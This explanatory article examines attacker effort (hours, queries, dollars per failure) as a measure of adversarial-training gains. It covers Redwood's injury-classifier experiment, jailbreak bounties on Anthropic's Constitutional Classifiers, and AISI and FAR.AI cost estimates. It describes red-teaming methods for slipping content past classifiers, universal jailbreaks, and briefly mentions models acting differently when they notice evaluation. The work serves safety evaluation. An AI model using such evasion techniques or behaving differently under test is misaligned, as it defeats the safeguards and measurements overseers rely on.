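# Attacker effort as a measure of the reliability gained from adversarial training

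## What attacker effort is and how it is counted

Attacker effort is the time, queries or money an attacker spends per failure found in an AI system. Researchers use it to judge adversarial training, in which they find inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. If an attacker needed ten minutes to find a failure before the training and needs an hour afterwards, the training has had some effect. The size of that effect is harder to judge because it depends a good deal on what the researchers counted.

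Adversarial training began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories and can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. For today's language models, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, showing the model malicious inputs and rewarding it for resisting them (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026, *GPT-Red*). Many of these inputs come from red-teamers, people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find failures. OpenAI built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, meaning a model or program that searches for failures without a person guiding each attempt. GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes a defender model fail, the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing its task, and the two improve against each other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. One reason to build such an attacker is that fixed collections of attacks are small, so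 a model can learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

For most purposes a good average is enough. A coding assistant that gets one request in a thousand wrong is still useful. But a system with the same failure rate whose mistakes can't be undone will make about a thousand of them in a million actions. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, use the term "high-stakes" for settings where a single action can be catastrophic. A model in such a setting has to do its ordinary task well and also avoid a defined catastrophic failure for as long as it is in use. Engineers count this kind of reliability in nines, with three nines meaning 99.9%. In an interview that Filan (2022) published as *Training for Very High Reliability*, Daniel Ziegler said the team had hoped for many nines and had not got them. Asked how low the risk of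 catastrophe would have to be, he answered "very, very low" and gave no number.

### Why random testing runs out

The failure rate of a system is the share of inputs met in actual use on which it fails. (A language model draws each answer partly at random, so the same query can go well nine times and badly the tenth. The chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour is called the elicitation probability.) The direct way to measure a failure rate *p* is to draw *n* inputs at random from actual use, run the system and check every result. Suppose all *n* go well. A system with failure rate *p* produces such a clean run with probability

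(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure in 19 such tests out of 20, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on *p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It has a long history in medicine, where a surgeon with no deaths in thirty operations might call the operation safe, although by this rule the death rate could still be as high as about 10%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. To show that an AI system's failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion trials without a failure.

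A million test queries will not reliably reveal a failure that occurs on average once in a million queries. The expected number of failures is one, but the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, so more than a third of such tests would show no failure. A service that then handled a billion queries would fail this way about a thousand times. A tail failure is one so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it.

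Somebody also has to check the trials. Ziegler and colleagues tested filters meant to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. They had people label 100,033 story excerpts twice each, with a third opinion where the first two disagreed. The best filter missed two injuries and the worst missed three, so even more than 200,000 human judgements were too few to rank the filters. Measuring each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as much labelling.

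The rule of three also assumes that every failure is recognised, since a missed failure is counted as a clean trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to methods for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "zero events" result how thorough the search for harm was. If the test inputs differ from those of actual use, the bound describes a different population of inputs.

### Effort in the place of time

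Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues proposed two substitute measures. The first is the failure rate on a collection of inputs that attackers designed to provoke the failure. The second, attacker effort, is how hard it is to find a new failure with a given style of attack. Attackers look where failures are likely, so they find them within minutes or hours, and two models that look identical after 100,000 random samples may differ clearly in how long attackers take to find a failure.

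The idea is about three decades older than that experiment. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, started from reliability theory, the branch of engineering that describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Computer security had no comparable measure. The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" ranked systems largely by the safeguards they included, and a higher rank did not establish that a system would resist attack any better in use. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure a system's behaviour in use. Time to the next breach was not enough, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without one, so they replaced time with the attacker's effort.

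Effort in their sense could be hours, though more often it would be an indirect measure of several things together, including money and the attacker's experience and ability. They give the example of a bribe. Offering it takes no time to speak of, and its chance of success depends on its size. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, then

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

is the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort *e*, and the mean of *E* is the mean effort to the next breach.

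The number of breaches per year also depends on how much effort attackers spend. If the mean effort per breach is 50 hours and attackers spend 500 hours a year on the system, the owner should expect about ten breaches a year, or about one a decade if attackers spend only five hours a year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left the amount of attacking out of their measure because it is hard to find out, and because they thought it more natural to treat security as a property of the system, given some level of attack.

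The simplest model gives every unit of effort the same chance of success, regardless of what came before. Littlewood and colleagues had doubts about this because attackers will probably try their best ideas first, which lowers the rate of finds as effort mounts, but also learn from failed attempts, which raises it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but in 1993 nobody knew whether they did. *R*(*e*) might even level off above zero, which would mean there is some chance that no amount of effort would produce a breach. Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments with "tame" attackers, and Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues describe the pilot that followed in *On measurement of operational security*. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) then reported two experiments on measuring effort and reward in *Towards operational measures of computer security*.

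The 1993 paper's advice on where to start applies directly to catastrophic AI failures. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that had modest security requirements, because only those would yield enough breaches to study. They wrote that attempts to evaluate ultra-high reliability in software had been "notably unsuccessful".

### The units and the arithmetic

If attackers find failures at a constant rate, and find *k* of them in a total of *T* hours, the estimated mean time per failure is *T*/*k*. Ziegler and colleagues calculated minutes per failure this way, dividing the total time contractors spent attacking a filter by the number of successful attacks. The total must include sessions in which attackers found no failures, because leaving them out would make the system look weaker than it is.

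When *k* is zero, the rule of three applies in another form. With a mean of *m* hours per find, the chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is e^(−*H*/*m*), which falls to 5% when *H* is three times *m*. So *H* hours without a find put the mean above about *H*/3 at 95% confidence. For example, 300 such hours support only a mean above 100 hours. This is standard practice outside AI. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2009) covers samples with zero events, for both fractions and rates of occurrence. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, part of a manual for reliability software, warns against a popular shortcut that uses 50% confidence. For 300 hours without a find, the shortcut gives a mean of about 430 hours, at which a test of that length has an even chance of finding nothing.

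In the constant-rate model, even a well-measured mean overstates the effort most attackers need. 63% of attackers succeed before they reach the mean, and one in ten succeeds within about a tenth of it.

Many published figures give the time to the first failure, which is a single observation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden requests, here about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one, roughly forty times as long. If jailbreaks were found at the same constant rate for both models, the later model would still take at least forty times as long in about one comparison in 41. The result is therefore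 decent evidence that the later model was harder to break, but poor evidence that it was forty times harder. The tasks also differed, because the attack on the earlier model was already public, while the expert had to invent the attack on the later one.

Hours are also an imprecise measure of effort. The institute expects that a novice would have taken far longer. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, which continues research that Littlewood and colleagues began, counts the attacker's education, skill and experience as part of effort.

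Queries are easier to log than hours. Wallace and colleagues plot the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds against the number of queries to the defender. With the same number of queries, the same attacking model succeeded more often when it received each result before trying again than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. A count of queries therefore means little without a description of how the attacker used them. The result is also direct evidence of the learning that makes a constant rate doubtful.

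Measuring effort in money makes different attackers comparable but requires more assumptions. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, they applied the rule of three, which implies that if 1,000 candidates all fail, at most about three per thousand would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 333 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak, which they estimated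 would cost more than $14,200.

They describe that sum as the least an attacker will have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. The rule bounds only the average, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. It also covers only random draws from this pool of techniques, not methods that adapt to the target's responses. The dollar figures also depend on the attacker's procedure. In a second, more elaborate estimate, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in chemistry costs $102 if the attacker screens each candidate on eight requests before testing it fully, and $719 if the attacker tests every candidate fully. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the figures assume an attacker who already has the organisation's tools and are not market prices.

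Hours without a find are the natural unit for a bounty, a payment offered to anyone who finds a defined kind of failure. Participants mostly work unsupervised, so *H* has to come from their own records or a guess, and any error in *H* makes the bound *H*/3 wrong by the same proportion.

### Misuse and the system's own failures

All these counts measure how hard a system is for outsiders to misuse, not how often it would fail catastrophically without anyone trying to make it fail. The UK AI Security Institute covers the two in separate chapters. Its chapter on safeguards reports hours of expert effort, while its chapter on loss of control reports, among other things, success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Those rates rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

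Littlewood and colleagues drew much the same distinction. They proposed effort as a measure only for intentional breaches, and set accidental ones aside because existing reliability methods, which use time as the variable, could already deal with them. Ziegler and colleagues applied the measure to accidental failures. They were concerned about a future system causing a catastrophe of its own accord, and used attackers to find out whether it would.

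Attacker effort could be used to estimate reliability in actual use, because an input that causes a failure does so whoever or whatever supplied it. Littlewood and colleagues picture a fault as a region in the space of all possible inputs, and the system fails whenever an input lands there. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt by an attacker lands in such a region, and *p* the chance that a random input from actual use does. The search advantage, *A* = *q*/*p*, is how many times more likely the attacker's attempt is to cause a failure. Effort gives an estimate of *q*, and *p* is then *q*/*A*. The same effort count, such as one failure found per thousand attempts, therefore implies a failure rate of one in a million if the search advantage is a thousand, and one in a billion if it is a million.

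The calculation assumes that the system responds to an input the same way whether it comes from a tester or from ordinary use. A model that recognises it is or may be undergoing a test (evaluation awareness) might respond differently. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few transcripts models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

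## The injury-classifier experiment of 2022

In its first year Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab with about a dozen technical staff, tried to build a language-model system that would read three sentences of a story and add a fourth in which nobody ever got hurt. Injuries stood in for whatever a more powerful system must never do. Surge AI, a labelling company that supplied many of the people for the project, described the aim as 99.999% reliability at spotting violent text, or missing one violent passage in 100,000.

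Redwood deliberately chose a question that no computer program can settle, namely whether a sentence describes an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan that real catastrophes will probably be just as hard to define in code. Researchers with an automatic checker might also be tempted to run far more checks than human judges could.

The system combined a generator and a classifier. The generator, which Redwood had trained on fan fiction, had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and wrote candidate sentences. The classifier had 304 million parameters and estimated the probability that each candidate contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the candidate and drew another, up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues applied adversarial training only to the classifier, so a failure in this experiment is an injury that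 the classifier lets through.

The experiment's broad definition of injury covered any new harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death, and any sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than a reader would have expected. Hints also counted if the most natural reading was that somebody had been hurt. An allusion to a dead relative could therefore count as a failure just as a stabbing would, which makes the effort figures harder to interpret.

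### Three rounds of attack

The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story snippets that people had labelled. Each snippet was a three-sentence opening plus one continuation. About 10% of the snippets described an injury, compared with 2.4% in a random sample, because the researchers had picked out violent passages.

In the first round, contractors wrote their own snippets. A web page showed them the classifier's score for each attempt, and they could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, provided they still considered it injurious. This produced 1,492 snippets for training.

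For the second round, the researchers had GPT-3, a language model far larger than the classifier, paraphrase the earlier snippets. They kept the versions that got past the classifier, 12,514 of them in the training set. Only 21% still described an injury. People had to check them all, but checking a snippet is much quicker than inventing one.

In the third round, contractors edited existing violent snippets using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. The tool also suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score, and the contractor made sure the snippet still described an injury. In one logged session, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. The round produced 4,904 training snippets. Partway through, the researchers retrained the classifier on the data they had so far, and the time contractors took to find each failure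 rose from 13 minutes to 22.

Automated attackers did less well. Ziegler and colleagues tried several attacks from the research literature, and also tried to train a language model as an attacker, without success. Ziegler told Filan that part of the difficulty is that a program can alter a sentence until the classifier passes it, but a person still has to judge whether the sentence describes an injury. A second model that could judge this reliably would have been a better classifier than the one being attacked.

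The researchers then had the baseline classifier to compare with three others, one for each further batch of attacks. They trained each of the four on 166,210 snippets, removing an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so any advantage the final classifier had over the baseline came from the kind of data, not the amount. About 11% of the final classifier's training set was adversarial.

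### Setting the threshold

A classifier that rejects everything never fails, so the filter's strictness had to be limited. Ziegler and colleagues had raters compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, and looked for the lowest threshold that kept quality nearly the same. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for how often raters preferred the filtered continuation had to stay above 48%, where 50% means no loss of quality. This gave thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system rejects a continuation even if the classifier gives it a 99.5% chance of being harmless.

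Filters this strict threw out about a quarter of harmless snippets, and more than half of what the generator proposed in use. Yet in a test on 5,000 openings, raters preferred the filtered sentence over the unfiltered one 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding half of them does little harm to quality. Ziegler agreed with Filan that a task with fewer acceptable answers would probably lose more quality under equally strict filtering.

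The snippets contractors wrote for training only had to score below 5%, a threshold about 25 times laxer. Ziegler and colleagues chose it to get more data, but acknowledged that the data might represent the filter's actual failures less well.

### Minutes per failure

To measure attacker effort, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor one of the four classifiers each working day, without revealing which. Contractors spent roughly equal total time on each classifier, and facing the same one all day gave them a chance to learn its weaknesses. Two other people labelled every submission, a third settled disagreements, and only confirmed injuries counted. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier with and without the tool.

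With the tool, the mean time per failure rose from 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) against the baseline to 26 minutes (24 to 29) against the final classifier. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes (16 to 24) to 44 minutes (31 to 67), a factor of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5). The 44-minute estimate is much less precise than the 26-minute one, and its wide interval is roughly what one would expect from finding 25 failures.

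Ziegler and colleagues give the increase without tools as a tripling in the abstract on the conference proceedings' website, but as a doubling, from 20 minutes to 44, in the proceedings paper itself and the later online version. The paper's figures are the ones to use, though a tripling lies within the interval.

In the larger experiment, the tool reduced the time contractors took to find each failure by about a third against the baseline classifier and by about 40% against the final one. The reduction had looked roughly tenfold in an earlier, informal trial, where one contractor attacking an intermediate classifier found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it. That estimate is uncertain because the contractor found only a single failure without the tool.

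### The random sample

The 100,033 randomly drawn snippets were too few to rank the four classifiers. They contained 2,447 injuries, and the baseline and the final classifier each missed two of them, a rate of 0.08% (95% interval about 0.01% to 0.3%).

A classifier that misses an average of two injurious snippets per test will miss none in about one test out of seven, so even a perfect result for the final classifier would have been weak evidence that it was better. To reliably detect a halving of the miss rate with a separate sample for each classifier, the researchers would have needed samples large enough for the baseline to miss around 45 injuries, which means labelling more than two million snippets per classifier.

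The rate is also about 80 times higher than the one in 100,000 that Surge AI described as the aim. By the rule of three, confirming that target would take about 300,000 violent passages without a miss. Since 2.4% of snippets are violent, a random sample would need some 12 million snippets to contain that many.

The four classifiers missed only four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious. It mentioned in passing that a character had died. The baseline and both intermediate classifiers missed it and the final one caught it, which is the only hint of progress in the random sample. But the final classifier missed a snippet that the other three caught, which said that somebody hadn't looked well and might only have meant that he was drunk. Labellers had to decide whether such cases were injuries, because a miscommunication with the vendor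 had removed the "Unsure" option from the test.

How often the whole system fails is a slightly different quantity. A violent opening tends to produce violent continuations, so the system has to draw several times, and every draw gives the classifier another chance to let an injury through. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting. For each opening *x* they generated 100 alternative continuations and recorded the share *a*(*x*) that the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is then

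*F* = Σ *w*(*x*)·*c* / Σ *w*(*x*), with *w*(*x*) = 1/*a*(*x*)

where the sums run over the accepted snippets and *c* is 1 if the snippet contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't. This gave 30 failures per million sentences for the baseline and 22 for the final classifier, with wide and overlapping intervals.

| | Baseline | Final classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
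| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injurious snippets missed, of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Failures per million filtered sentences | 30 (0–70) | 22 (0–56) |

Ziegler and colleagues warn that even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the sample may just by luck have contained no heavily weighted miss. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and added up to roughly 100,000, so a single miss with the maximum weight would have raised the estimate from 22 per million to about 1,000 per million.

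Small numbers don't fully explain the lack of a visible gain. The researchers compared the classifiers at twenty thresholds between 0.01% and 10%. Every classifier misses more at the looser thresholds, which makes differences easier to see, but there was still no meaningful difference. A large gain on ordinary stories therefore looks unlikely, though the results don't rule out a smaller one.

Ziegler told Filan that in hindsight the result was not that surprising. He loosely matched the two measures to two ways a system hiding bad intentions might fail. It could wait for some striking change that showed it was in real use, and attackers try to find out how it behaves in such unusual situations. Or it could fail at random, so rarely that a test would probably miss it. The contractors' edited snippets looked quite unlike ordinary stories, so training on them mostly addressed the unusual situations.

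### Two gains that readers confused

Without a filter, 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury. With the final classifier, the estimate was about 0.002%, roughly a thousand times lower. Nearly all of that reduction came from ordinary training and the strict threshold, since the baseline classifier had already reached 0.003% before any adversarial training. Adversarial training instead doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure.

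In the comments under Redwood's first announcement, readers conflated attacker effort with the failure rate on ordinary inputs. One asked how the effort could have only doubled when failures had fallen by three orders of magnitude, then concluded that the same change had improved reliability a thousandfold on ordinary inputs and twofold on adversarial ones. Another congratulated the team on the thousandfold reduction.

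The announcement also included a different thousandfold figure, which added to the confusion. Redwood had calculated that finding one failure of the baseline by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. This ratio is a kind of search advantage, measured in money instead of attempts, and does not measure how much the classifier improved. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also beat random sampling by a wide margin. The later timings support this objection, because 20 minutes of a contractor's time is still hundreds of times cheaper than $10,000.

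Another commenter had hoped for a classifier that no unassisted person could break, and thought that doubling the effort attackers needed fell well short of that. Several doublings might add up to real safety, but the first is probably the easiest to achieve. A member of the team replied that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of this size. The doubling of effort does not by itself show that rare failures became less frequent.

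### What the contractors found and what they missed

Ziegler and colleagues tested each classifier on the snippets that contractors had written to defeat the others. The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at the earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that the training had introduced few new weaknesses.

Some of this pattern comes from how the snippets were selected. Contractors could submit a snippet only if the classifier they were attacking accepted it, so that classifier fails on every snippet in its own set, and almost any other classifier will do better on it. The difference between the two directions is harder to explain this way, and is decent evidence that the final classifier was more robust to this style of attack.

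The failures also seemed to become milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each snippet had defeated, rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity). The average rating was lower for the classifiers with more adversarial training. The worst of the ten snippets for the baseline classifier referred to the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst for the final classifier implied that somebody's father had died. Forty ratings by one person are weak evidence, and the researchers called the judgement subjective.

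Contractors also had a good reason to produce mild failures. They were instructed to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury doubtful. The 26 minutes is therefore mostly the time it took to find a borderline failure.

A researcher with the same tool, trying for about an hour, got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. Ziegler, writing under his forum username dmz (2022), described a similar case in a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. A colleague needed about 40 minutes to write a continuation containing "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below the threshold. The two snippets have almost the same opening, so they may be variations on one discovery. Even so, one such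 sentence is enough to show that adversarial training had not removed the glaring failures, and the contractors' average did not reveal this.

The follow-up post also reports results at a threshold of 50%, the natural dividing line between "probably an injury" and "probably not". At that threshold, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets harmless, although 79% of the matching training data counted as injurious. Yet at the strict threshold of 0.18%, it caught nearly all injuries in held-out snippets of the kinds it had trained on. A snippet with a score of 1%, for example, would be caught at the strict threshold but labelled harmless at 50%. The training had raised the scores of adversarial snippets just enough for a very cautious filter to stop them, without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them.

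dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from telltale signs. Snippets that contractors had edited word by word with a tool read strangely, and a classifier can learn to give strange text a slightly higher score without getting any better at noticing injuries. That would account for the doubled search time, the good results on other attack sets and the flat random sample all at once. It remains a suspicion, since nobody ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations, such as measuring scores on harmless snippets edited in the same way.

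### Redwood's second thoughts

In the follow-up post, Ziegler wrote that the tone of the first announcement had been "too positive" and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. He said the team regretted giving a misleading impression and had added a note to the original post saying so. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

He also did not think the team had shown that adversarial training can't work, because too many of its choices could explain the outcome. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic that worked and kept reusing it. With frequent retraining, the classifier might have learned to stop each tactic, forcing contractors to find others. Paying contractors for the most flagrant failures instead of the lowest scores would have put more flagrant failures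 into the training data.

The broad definition of injury also caused trouble, because the classifier had to get every doubtful case right. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained against a wide definition and tested against a narrow, strict one, which would have left a margin of safety between them. Many of the classifier's failures probably happened because a small model didn't understand the passage, and a larger model would have avoided some of them without any advance in adversarial training. For later work, Ziegler preferred tasks that only a capable model can fail badly.

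Redwood went on to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise every failure. These were less realistic than Ziegler had wanted, but the team could test many more attacks and training methods without waiting for contractors.

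## The view that effort is the right measure against human attackers

Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors to learn about a failure that nobody would be trying to cause. Effort is a more direct measure when the danger is a person misusing a model, because that person has to do much the same thing as a red-teamer. Somebody who wants a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon, for example, has to keep trying until an answer gets through. The time, skill and money this takes determine who can get that help, no matter how rarely the model would fail on ordinary questions.

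FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "every frontier AI model has a price to break", and uses that price to measure robustness. Anthropic takes a similar view in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of a new defence. It accepts that some jailbreaks may get through but believes that attackers will need "far more effort" to find them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that attacker effort matters because it delays misuse. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it doesn't expect safeguards to stop misuse altogether. It also expects dangerous capabilities to become cheap, because the cost of building a model of any given ability has fallen quickly. Strong defences on the most capable models can still delay wide access to those capabilities. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments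 can regulate and society can prepare.

Making jailbreaks take more effort can reduce misuse in two ways: attackers get fewer jailbreaks from the same hours of work, and some of them give up. Suppose attackers spend a combined 1,000 hours a year on a model and need an average of 10 hours per jailbreak, which gives about 100 jailbreaks a year. If the average rises to 100 hours and they still spend 1,000 hours, the number falls to ten. If the extra effort also deters most of them, so that they spend only 100 hours a year, it falls to one. The second effect applies only to misuse, because accidents can't be deterred.

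Long attacks are also easier to notice. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts will probably set off the provider's filters many times, and Anthropic says it could watch for such users and investigate them.

The argument depends on attackers needing a lot of help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, reason that a non-expert gains much from a model only if it reliably gives detailed, correct answers to most of the questions that a long technical process raises. They therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks. As an illustration, they describe a process of many steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers were useless and the steps independent, an attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues say that real steps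 are neither independent nor equally hard. A patient attacker can also retry a failed step.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are filters placed around a model. One checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained them mainly on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

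To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of 800 whose applications a Claude model had graded for effort, skill and ethics. They counted 183 as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries, of which the classifiers blocked at least three.

Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, based on a checklist of details. Participants had a description of the defence, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

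Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were relevant. No report answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring answers earned points on the checklist without giving an attacker much usable help. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

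One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues set it aside because they learned nothing about the classifiers from it. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error just as well.

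Participants' hours were not recorded, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided the programme into periods of equal length and counted a participant as working throughout any period in which that participant sent a query. They chose the period length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants in a survey midway through the programme. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that range. Checks on held-back survey data showed that the method's intervals were too narrow, since it took a nominal 99.9% interval to contain the reported total nine times out of ten.

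The estimate's weak point is its reliance on self-reported hours. Participants received $50 per survey response regardless of the hours they reported, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate anyway. Their interval doesn't account for this. If everyone had reported twice the hours they worked, the true total would be about half the estimate.

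Since no report qualified, the *H*/3 rule gives a lower bound on the mean effort to find a universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 1,570 hours with a total of 4,720 hours, and about 1,080 with a total of 3,242. This calculation treats all participants' hours as interchangeable, but active participants averaged only about 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 60 hours of building on earlier failures, most participants stopped well short of that, and their combined hours are poor evidence about what a longer attack would find.

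The bounds also depend on what counts as a failure. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. If answering more than six questions had been enough, the effort would have been about 520 hours for each of the nine reports, below the lower bound for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues address part of this objection by combining each participant's reports, since real attackers can also use several jailbreaks.

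All these figures are for a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A chatbot that refused everything would take infinite effort to jailbreak, so an effort figure means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. It blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, but those attacks were machine-generated, so the 4,720 hours are not direct evidence about that version.

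### The public demonstration and the successor systems

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order. Anthropic reported that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

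Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mean of about 660 to more than 100,000 hours per jailbreak. If the prototype's mean had been 3,700 hours, the earlier bounty of 4,720 hours would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none. The two results therefore don't show that either system was harder to break.

The timing of the four successes is more informative, because if attackers succeeded at a constant rate and worked equally hard every day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days of seven would be under 1%. The successes came late partly because nobody could reach the eighth question without passing the first seven. Anthropic also announced prizes only on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort. But attackers probably also learned as they went, and if so, a bound that assumes a constant success rate overstates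 how long a persistent attacker would need.

Anthropic thinks the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could update them in normal use. Both points seem right, but the first applies less to an attacker with enough training to recognise a good answer.

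Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report further bounties on four systems, again with eight questions. They counted a find as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last-generation system used separate classifiers for messages and answers. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the message that prompted it. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that uses more compute. The production system does the same, but it screens traffic with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal signals and uses very little compute.

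| System | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system looks nearly four times as hard to break as the last-generation one, but that estimate rests on a single find. If the two were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight finds in 993,000 queries. Luck alone would produce a gap that large a little under 5% of the time. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the bounties.

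The results look less favorable when measured in hours. Four of the finds against the last-generation system were universal at the half-detail standard, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one universal find against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk find against the production system, which was not universal, took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues put the total effort on that system at 1,736 hours, so the successful attacker spent less than a fiftieth of the total. Both numbers matter for deterrence, because someone deciding whether to start faces the average effort, failures included, while a talented attacker may need only 30 hours.

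Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the production system in 1,736 hours, so its *H*/3 bound is about 580 hours. The prototype's bound is much higher, at 1,570 hours, even though Cunningham and colleagues consider the production system the most robust of the four they tested. The difference arises because people spent less time attacking the production system, and when nobody succeeds, the bound depends only on the hours of testing.

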